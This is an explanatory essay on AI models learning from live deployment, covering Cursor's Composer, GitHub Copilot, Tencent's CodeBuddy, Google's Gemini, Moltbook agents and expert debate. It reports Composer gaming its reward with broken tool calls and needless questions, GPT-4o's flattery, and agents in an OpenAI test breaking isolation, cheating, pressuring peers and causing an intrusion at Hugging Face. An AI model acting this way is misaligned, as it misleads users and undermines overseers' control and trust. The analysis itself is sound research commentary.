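Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Cursor had trained it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but a simulation can reproduce a computer much more accurately than it can reproduce the person giving instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company adds training on real sessions:

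1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens of interaction.
2. The system turns those responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the new version does not do significantly worse, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

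Each cycle takes about five hours, so four can run in a day. As with Tab, this speed keeps the training data close to what the current model does.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. Edits by the improved model remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often (a rise from 80 to about 82 in every 100, for example). Users also sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. Cursor reported these figures itself and did not give a margin of error, the number of users or the length of the test.

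The improvements are small and could have several causes. An edit may stay in the codebase because the code is better, or because the agent attempted a smaller, safer change. Users may also complain less because they wait less.

In tests of Copilot, users' reactions changed even when the model stayed the same. In one experiment in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), two groups had the same model, but for one group the editor stopped showing suggestions that the user had already ignored. That group dismissed 22.4 per cent fewer suggestions, with no significant change in the number it accepted. In another experiment, Microsoft introduced a new model without adapting the editor to it, and dismissals rose by 12.2 per cent. With the editor adapted, dismissals were 10.1 per cent lower than under the old system, although this result was no longer statistically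 significant after correcting for the number of measures tested.

Cursor was comparing versions of a model, so a change to the editor probably doesn't explain its results. But the Copilot tests show that a drop in complaints is weak evidence of greater ability. A better measure would be whether the updated model can complete tasks the earlier one couldn't, and Cursor hasn't published that comparison for its live training.

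The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 per cent for Composer 1.5. Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 per cent, by training it further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The results show that Cursor could make a large advance in ability without relying on training from live use. The 17-point rise over Composer 1.5 doesn't prove that a model learns more from simulation than from users, because a benchmark score and an A/B test measure different things.

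Cursor's announcement of the next version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, supports the same conclusion. It attributes the improvement to harder tasks, 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, and written hints inserted where the model had gone wrong, much like the hints in OpenClaw-RL. It doesn't mention live feedback, but this may only be because the announcement concentrates on what had changed and live feedback was no longer new.

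Outside tests can't settle the matter, because they measure the finished product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 in fast mode cost $0.44 per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, about a tenth of what one competing agent cost. The low cost could come from any part of its training or from the size of the underlying model. In June 2026, Cursor was training its next model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much computation as earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

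### Whose sessions enter the pool

Cursor doesn't learn from all its users. ConductAtlas' *cursor data use privacy overview*, which tracks the company's terms, found in September 2026 that Cursor may train on code, prompts and editing actions when its Privacy Mode setting is off. In the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a user quotes the company as saying more than half of its users have the setting on.

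Fewer than half of the users therefore supply the training data. Hundreds of millions of requests a day probably provide enough data, but the users who are left out may work differently from the rest. Companies with confidential code have the strongest reason to turn Privacy Mode on. If they do so more often than hobbyists, the training data will contain too few of the problems that arise in large private codebases, and programmers who work on those codebases will get a model tuned to other people's work.

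Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. This would keep a larger group's habits from overriding a smaller group's. It would also divide what Composer learns from its users, so a rare fix found at one company would no longer reach the others unless Cursor also trained a shared model.

Data can also reach a larger pool than users expect. The same privacy setting governs Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor helped develop for SpaceX, according to a reply in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*. But engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot's introduction in August 2026, and Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.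 The investigation doesn't establish that this happened, but it shows that a company has to track where each session goes once several products and owners share the same systems.

### Broken commands and needless questions

A model that learns from rewards may raise its score without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

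Composer sometimes produced an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor at first excluded these examples from training. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the excluded examples carried no penalty.

If an agent scores 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a hard task, its expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken tool calls aren't penalised, so their share grows. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

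The second case was harder to notice because clarifying questions are often welcome. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower its score. If it asked the user a question instead, there was no edit to penalize. Composer learned to put off risky edits this way, and the share of responses in which it edited code began to fall. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, editing would otherwise have dropped sharply.

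In a simple version of the reward, the penalty for asking a question determines how unsure the agent must be before it should ask. Suppose the agent scores 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and 0 for a question. If the user keeps the edit with probability *p*, the expected score for editing is 2*p* − 1, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 50 per cent. If a question scores −0.2 instead, the agent should edit once *p* is above 40 per cent. If a question scores −1, the agent should never ask, even when its edit is almost certain to be wrong.

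The developer largely decides how much the agent does by itself when setting that reward. Live feedback made Composer less autonomous, which nobody had intended, though the agent may have been just as capable of making the edits. With a different reward, the same feedback could have made it too autonomous. A change in how much an agent does unaided is therefore poor evidence of what it can do.

Both behaviours also went slightly beyond Composer's original design, since Cursor had neither intended them nor tested for them before they appeared. Such surprises can also arise without live users. During Composer 2.5's training on artificial tasks, the model had to rebuild features that had been deleted from a program. In one case it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled a program file to reconstruct missing code.

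Longer tasks will change what products can learn from live feedback. In March 2026, Composer usually received a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours at a time, which would make reactions less frequent but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Asking too many questions would also become a bigger problem, since an agent might sit idle for hours waiting for an answer.

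### When users reward flattery

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better. But the reward can fail to capture what users want when they approve of an answer that serves them badly.

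On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they expressed anger or were about to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful separately, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse. Users' ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much because the company did not break down the causes.

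Unlike Composer's frequent updates, this was an ordinary release trained partly on past feedback. Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

An A/B test based on approval is poorly suited to catching this problem because it measures much the same thing that the training rewarded. Composer has some protection because code has to run, and a programmer who keeps a bad edit will often discover the fault later. But Composer's count of dissatisfied messages is more like ChatGPT's ratings, since an agent could reduce complaints by sounding confident about work it hadn't finished.

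After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early. These checks take time, so they are harder to fit in when a model is updated every five hours than when it is updated every few weeks.

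### Training on users' corrections

A correction contains more information than a rating, because it shows what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent uses corrections to train the code completion model in its CodeBuddy assistant. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working there, it takes the code now between those two points. A language model trims this to the part that would have been useful as a suggestion, and further checks remove errors and private details such as passwords. The completion model trains on what is left.

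At the time, more than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud used the product each day and averaged 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2 per cent of the number of requests made in a day.

The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months. Dong and colleagues kept the training set the same size and improved how they extracted, checked and mixed the examples. The rise therefore seems to come from using experience better rather than collecting more of it. They report monthly figures without a control group, so other changes may also have contributed.

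The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. As with Cursor Tab, part of the improvement may come from better-timed suggestions. Training on too many examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing also made the model withhold suggestions that could have helped. The best mix at this size had one such example for every ten with code.

Dong and colleagues' most relevant result for pooling comes from users outside Tencent Cloud. Their acceptance rate was 37.6 per cent with the new model, compared with 25.0 per cent for the model without the corrections. The share of code from the model was 40.6 per cent instead of 36.1. Corrections from one group of programmers evidently helped another group that had different projects and habits. Nobody trained a model on a single programmer's corrections for comparison, so it is unclear how much the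 variety of users mattered.

Dong and colleagues also increased the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000 and found that, apart from some irregular results, the model's output kept getting closer to what programmers had written. They take this as a sign that the model can keep improving for as long as people use the product, but a sevenfold increase in examples is too small to support that conclusion.

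### One company's experience in one model

Google provides the strongest controlled evidence from a product, although the pool covers only one company. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens from Google's internal software work, including code, reviewers' comments, documentation and records of how engineers had fixed faults. For one data set, the system found programs that failed to build and later built successfully, then used the edits in between as examples of a fix. The postcode fix also pairs a failure with whatever made it go away.

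Much of this experience came from people rather than from copies of the model, but later training stages also used records of which AI suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or rewritten. In September 2025, Kini and colleagues compared the customized model with ordinary Gemini in a blind, randomized test with 29,000 developers over seven working days. The developers mostly used the model as an agent that planned changes and edited several files.

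The customized model needed 23.1 per cent fewer iterations to do what a developer wanted. This is one of the few results from a product that bears directly on autonomy, because it means the agent got further with less human help. Developers also accepted 4.5 per cent more of its blocks of code, and the accepted code was 16.8 per cent more likely to remain in the final submission. Remaining in the final submission is a stricter test than being accepted, because other engineers at Google review the code before it becomes final.

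Users reported that ordinary Gemini took more turns to get Google's internal build rules and imports right, so the advantage seems to come largely from local knowledge that a general model couldn't have learned. Some of that knowledge might also work as text in the model's context, but Kini and colleagues didn't test this.

The project also ran into catastrophic forgetting on a commercial scale. Kini and colleagues first continued training the finished Gemini model, but its general abilities collapsed. They then started from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixed in some of the original training data, a remedy called replay.

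| Test | Ordinary Gemini | First attempt | Earlier start with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 45.8% | 11.9% | 39.0% |
| Writing code from a description | 74.6% | 36.3% | 70.3% |
| Competitive programming | 16.6% | 1.3% | 12.0% |

The remedy recovered most of the loss. In a separate comparison, the customized model did 5 per cent better than ordinary Gemini at repairing public software but 16 per cent worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. A company that wants help with its own code may accept that trade-off, but users of a general assistant might not.

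### Sales and driving

Outside coding, a system can sometimes learn from results instead of approval. *SalesLoop* (2026) presents a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the outcomes. In a 160-day A/B test in two Chinese provinces, sales rose by 4.7 per cent in one (*p* = 0.047) and by 8.7 per cent in the other (*p* = 0.002). Each salesperson who used it closed 1.6 to 2.7 more sales over the period. The first result is only just statistically significant. The system did the same narrow job throughout, so the test shows better performance at a known task rather than any new ability.

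Driving fleets seem well suited to pooling, since a company can train on recordings from many cars and send the new software to all of them. Crash rates can show whether the cars are becoming safer, but not whether pooling is the reason. Between versions, the company may also change the model, the sensors, the maps or the simulated training, and the cars may move to easier or harder roads. To isolate the effect of pooling, the company would have to train versions on recordings from different numbers of cars and test them under the same conditions, much as Cliqz did with its search data.

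## Agents that meet on open or shared networks

Cursor, Tencent and Google each decide what their products learn from one user and pass on to others. Agents can also meet on a network and exchange what they know with nobody in charge. In 2026, a huge population of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exchanged millions of comments and hardly changed in response. But during tests at OpenAI in July of that year, a much smaller population of agents was dividing up work within about a day, even though they should have had no contact.

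### Two million accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in communities devoted to a topic and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and typically check the site every few hours. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that they also work as personal assistants or coding tools for their owners and post on the side.

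Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined the site's activity up to 8 February. More than two million agents had registered, but only 38,830 had posted and 18,285 had commented. The researchers represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers so they could measure how much two posts differed in meaning. They then looked for signs that agents responded to one another.

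One test checked whether agents adjusted their posts in response to votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular 30 per cent by votes, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular group and away from the unpopular one. For example, if the current posts are at a distance of 0.30 from both groups, and the next ten are 0.25 from the popular group and 0.35 from the unpopular one, the agent's progress is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. On Moltbook, average progress was about zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

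The researchers also tested whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it, as they might if the agent had learned from it. They compared about 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment with 20 from after it. The agents' posts became no more similar to the posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day.

The population didn't develop lasting leaders either, since the most influential accounts changed from day to day. To look for a shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and five of those drew references to users or posts. Only one drew valid references, and the recommendations there were inconsistent with each other.

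These tests measured what agents wrote about, which is only part of what they might learn. An agent that read about the postcode fix on Moltbook could complete more bookings for its owner and still post about philosophy. Nobody measured whether the agents got better at their other jobs. The tests also depended on prolific accounts. A full comparison of the 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after it needs 40 posts, but the average author had written between seven and eight.

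*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of influence. The study followed 148,000 agents for a month and compared their posts with each agent's description of itself. Of 9,214 agents with enough posts, 71 per cent moved away from their description after their most popular post, which the researchers attribute to the reward of receiving votes. But agents also drifted from their descriptions during their first week in any case, so later posts would tend to be further away even if votes had no effect. Li, Li and Zhou's test, which shuffled the votes, is better because it keeps this drift and removes only the link to popularity.

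On 9 February, posts for trading a Moltbook token made up 96 per cent of the day's posts, and agents in communities on other subjects complained about them. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as enforcement of shared norms. The complaints show that agents reacted to what they read, but not that they acquired a skill. Sustained exchange was rare, with mutual comments between only 2.9 per cent of pairs.

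### Patterns that look human

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers a longer period, with 184,909 active agents and more than 4 million posts up to October 2026. It reports many of the statistical patterns known from human social media. Discussion sizes were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little. Interest also faded at a rate similar to that on human social media, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

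Votes followed a different pattern. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook (10^0.79 ≈ 6.2). The difference persisted when the researchers allowed for downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post.

Heavy tails can arise from much simpler behavior than forming a society and learning from one another, so the human-like patterns alone don't show that the agents did either. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, showed this with another population, OpenAI test agents that edited several small German wikis in May and June 2026. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The agents used the wikis to help one another with timed questions about public statistics. An agent on the fourth question would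 write down the questions it had been asked and its answers, so that an agent still on the second could prepare.

The researchers simulated how these agents chose a page to write on. In the model, an agent creates a new page 26 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks one of the latest 100 edits at random and goes to the page that was edited. The simulated agent has no information about which pages are useful.

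| User names that wrote on a page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 21% | 19% |
| 10 or more | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 or more | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 or more | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The model comes close because each edit moves a page back to the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. A page can therefore become popular without being good. Similar copying explained the agents' choice of user names and wording.

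Moltbook is a different site, so this doesn't prove that its agents were only copying, but it does mean that researchers can't use a heavy tail to tell copying from learning. If every agent repeated whichever note about the booking site it saw first, one note might spread to thousands of agents whether or not it worked. The pattern of popularity would look the same either way, so researchers would have to count completed bookings to find out whether the note worked.

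### How much people steered the posts

People probably had a large part in some of Moltbook's most striking posts, which were about consciousness, a new religion or hostility to humans. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered on the site, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to verify that an agent was acting by itself.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate agents' scheduled activity from activity prompted by people. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.30.

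Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). Li traced six phenomena that had spread widely and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments, so a few operators could distort any average.

The timing measure is uncertain, though. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting will also post irregularly. Technical faults can also make posting irregular. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours in early February, and an agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 48 hours would score 1.5. Li found no relationship between the timing scores and either promotional wording in the posts or details of the agents' owners.

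After the shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li treats this as support for the measure, and it fits, since the first agents to return would be those whose owners were paying attention. But an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or request the posts.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia consider it implausible that people directed most individual interactions, because there were so many. Both views can be right if agents wrote most of the ordinary posts and people were behind many of the famous ones. The doubt also applies to the negative findings, because if an owner told an agent what to post, its failure to adapt to other agents is weak evidence about whether it could have learned from them.

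### The message board in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of computer-security skills. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They used this contact to try to cheat on the test, which led to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

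The exchange began when an agent asked for help with a task it couldn't solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the messages the investigators could classify, more than half shared information or ideas, and many of the rest were questions or requests. Agents also sent one another thousands of files, including code.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger computing budget. The earlier agent gave it notes on its findings and unfinished work. The new agent used the notes to decide what it didn't need to repeat, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent. The agents adopted words for claiming a job, objecting to a plan and telling others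 to stop, but they still sometimes interfered with one another's work.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This was partly because some agents ran trials that might ruin their own chance of passing and reported the results to the others. A lone agent gains little from a trial that ends its run, because it can't act on what it learns.

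Such a trial can be worthwhile for a group. Suppose one of 100 agents gives up its chance of success to run a trial, which has a 10 per cent chance of finding something that raises every other agent's chance by 20 percentage points. The group gains 0.1 × 99 × 0.2 = 1.98 successes on average and loses at most one. On the board, the loss was often smaller because agents recruited others that had little computing budget left or thought they had already failed. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure.

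After reading a paper about the test, the agents also came to share the mistaken assumption that OpenAI would apply a particular check. Much of their joint effort over the following days went into dealing with it.

### When contact becomes learning

Moltbook and the July test differed notably in the agents' purpose and the feedback they received. The wiki agents are a useful third case because they had even less time and memory than the Moltbook agents.

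| | Moltbook | Wikis, May and June | OpenAI test, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | None | The same sets of timed questions | The same test, and sometimes the same task |
| Ways to check what others wrote | Mostly votes and replies | Looking up the statistics again | Trying a method and seeing whether it worked |
| Lasting record | Posts, which fade from view quickly | Pages that outlasted their authors | Messages and files that later agents could use |
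| Models | Agents with many owners and personalities | Agents from one company's tests | About 95% one internal model |
| Signs of learning | Hardly any in the posts | Shared answers and conventions, but no scores to compare | Agents built on one another's results, but there was no control group |

A shared task is probably the most important condition. Agents on Moltbook had no job to finish there, so another agent's experience seldom helped them. In July, many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and a general solution found by one would have helped them all. Agents with identical tasks formed their own teams. Moltbook came closest to having a shared task during the flood of token posts, when agents or their owners had something to gain from doing the same thing.

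For contact to improve what a group knows, agents need to be able to tell good information from bad, as well as share a task. The wiki agents mostly copied in proportion to what they saw, so if half of the notes on a page used one form, about half of the newcomers used it too. This kind of copying leaves the mixture unchanged on average. Suppose instead that half of the notes about a site are right, and agents test each note before repeating it, discarding nine in ten of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. After one round, 91 per cent of the remaining notes are right, and after two, 99 per cent. The group then knows more that is correct, even if no agent is any cleverer.

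Moltbook's votes could hardly separate true beliefs from false ones. In De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's data, 86 per cent of the posts with comments had at least one upvote, and only 1.3 per cent had a downvote. In July, agents could try out many of one another's ideas on a computer and report what happened. They couldn't test the imaginary obstacle this way, because they couldn't see how OpenAI would score them while they were still working. Where the group had no test, it therefore spread a false belief as readily as a true one. The shared notes in the hospital database have the same weakness.

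The lasting record explains less of the difference, because Moltbook keeps its posts too. According to Ning Li, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents came from finding a new post, so an agent would rarely see an old post that had the answer it needed. The wiki agents also lacked a proper index, and 88 per cent of pages had no links pointing to them. But many pages were named after a source of test questions, and several agents often worked on the same questions at about the same time. A record seems to help when agents can find it as they need it.

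Similar models may have made cooperation easier in July, since agents could understand each other's shorthand and use each other's code with little adjustment. It's hard to say how much this mattered, because the small share of agents that used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Moltbook's agents shared the OpenClaw software without learning much from one another, though their underlying models and instructions could differ.

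There were other differences. OpenAI describes the main model in July as highly persistent, and some agents had enough computing budget to run for days, while a Moltbook agent might check the site every few hours. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate. All these conditions changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Planned teams that shared a forum, a task and an automatic scorer did beat independent agents, which supports the view that the combination helps.

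The July case also lacks a control group. The agents that never found the board are a poor comparison, because those that did usually had impossible tasks. The claim that no agent could have done it alone does not show that 1,200 cooperating agents achieved more than 1,200 separate agents would have with the same total computation. The estimate also depends on the investigators' judgement. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warn often made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

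The episode also involved one company and mainly a research model that it didn't intend to release. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An office assistant would rarely face so many impossible jobs, or have hundreds of copies stuck on the same kind of problem at once. The basic conditions might still arise when many copies have to use the same broken booking site.

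### Longer work and new goals

The board let work continue without human help after the agent that started it had stopped or passed it on. New agents joined on 10 and 11 July and could use what earlier agents had left. This made the agents more autonomous, although OpenAI had set the computing budgets that let some of them run for days. The group also depended on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply even though the messages remained on the board.

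It is much less clear whether the agents chose new goals. Most were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, though by means it hadn't authorized. They took on projects outside their own tasks and recognized that they weren't supposed to do some of this work. Those projects were new subgoals, but the agents mostly justified them as ways to pass the test.

The agents that risked their own chances are harder to explain this way, since a failed trial could help only the others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. This could be a goal of their own or a result of their training in collaboration, which the investigators didn't examine. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An agent could then work for days on a stranger's project because it had learned to accept requests, without choosing any goal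 itself.

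## What experts expect from learning across a whole deployment

For a few days, the agents on OpenAI's message board pooled what they found. Some people expect far more from a model that learned this way permanently, with copies working in every part of the economy. Others think such learning is unnecessary, or that companies will prevent it. Nobody has run a deployment of this kind, so the disagreement is mostly about assumptions.

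### Learning on the job as the missing piece

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has made a widely read case for learning on the job. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He returned to the subject in June 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Together, the two essays make this argument:

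1. The most valuable information for a model appears only in use. It includes what happens inside an organization, what people there want from the model and which mistakes the model makes.
2. Notes and long contexts can't hold enough of this information, so it has to return to the weights.
3. Copies can merge what they learn, which people can't do.
4. A model with copies throughout the economy would therefore learn every job at once, and might in effect become superintelligent without any new algorithm.

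Patel supports the first premise by describing the limits of current agent training. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout, and nobody can replay an election campaign or the first years of a business. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

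Patel illustrates the second premise with a saxophone lesson. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has only written notes on what went wrong. No series of such notes would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. The example is convincing for skills that are hard to describe, but many useful lessons, like the postcode fix, are easy to write down. When Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning from text with learning through weight updates, their agent learned more from text. The newsletter Pathways AI gives a broader reason to expect limits to what written lessons can convey. It cites research on tacit knowledge in which even structured interviews failed to capture most of what experts know.

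The first and third premises are also in tension, because the more local the valuable information is, the less anyone gains from merging it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. The answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides, so a model would have to learn to make that judgment there. A lesson that holds only in her laboratory would not help copies of the model elsewhere.

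Patel expects diminishing returns. He suggests that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand would each learn less, perhaps following a power law. If the error in a job were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, a million copies in one job would have 25 per cent of a single copy's error. If the same million were spread evenly over a thousand jobs, the error in each job would be 50 per cent of a single copy's.

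Going by these figures, merging mainly adds breadth. The merged model would have fair experience of every job, which no person has, but not extraordinary skill at any of them. Its weights would also have to store what it learned from all those jobs without one lesson interfering with another. That isn't assured, since the pooled models in Nath and colleagues' maze experiment did worse than agents that shared nothing, and Google's first attempt to customize Gemini ruined its general abilities.

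It is also unclear how the merging would work. Patel reports that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested specialized agents could go out to work and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on those lessons in batches. Pathways AI proposes giving each user a model that keeps learning, and periodically averaging the weights of all the models. It notes that averaging separately trained versions of a model often preserves much of what each can do. However, the longer the versions train apart, the more they diverge, a problem known as client drift. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel conceded that combining many users' weights may be harder than updating one user's, but he expects developers to manage it.

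Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares much of this view. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he described the system he wants to build as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn any job. It would go through a period of trial and error during deployment rather than being released as a finished product. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person.

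When Patel asked whether merging copies would set off an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth but wouldn't say how rapid, because much of the world moves at its own speed. He also expects companies to specialize. Once one company has used a lot of computation and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, others may choose a different field rather than repeat that work. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called the objection valid but didn't answer it, saying only that his intuition was still against it.

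### Whether long contexts and broad training are enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that learning on the job is necessary. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he argued that training on a wide range of tasks gives a model most skills before it starts a job, and that it can pick up much of the rest from its context. He thinks these two may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't sure.

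Amodei's main evidence comes from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seldom complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can read the code in minutes. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model had learned from its context what takes a new employee months. Both can be right, because a model can learn a job from context when the job leaves a good written record. Their dispute is about how many jobs leave one.

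Months of learning would also involve a lot of text. Amodei estimates that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, which is a long context today. If a million tokens equals one week of learning, six months would take 26 million. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem, which requires more memory to serve them and training at the same length. Patel later inferred from the training requirement that if training on short contexts doesn't prepare a model for long ones, training on short tasks may not prepare it for a job that lasts months. He admits he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark.

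Even an unlimited context would belong to one session, so it wouldn't by itself pool what copies learn from different users. A developer could add other users' experience to it, but as Patel points out, a context that grew with every user would soon be too expensive. So even if Amodei is right that one copy can become as good as an experienced employee, we still wouldn't know what a million copies could learn from one another.

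Others think the missing ability matters less than Patel thinks. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks current models would have a transformational impact even without the missing ability. If Mowshowitz is right, pooling could still bring a large gain, because a technology can change the economy while falling far short of its potential.

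Amodei also expects continual learning to be solved soon. In August 2025 he cited evidence that it is less difficult than it seems, and in February 2026 he saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years, a period that hasn't ended. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted, according to Transformer, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Douglas's forecast looks too optimistic so far, though his word "satisfying" is open to interpretation. Cursor updates a model from live use several times a day, but the measured gains were small and limited to one line of work. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. In November, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) described a research model that edited its own weights and had been tested only on mathematics. These developments are closer to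 Patel's June 2025 prediction that an incomplete early version of continual learning would appear well before anything that learns like a person.

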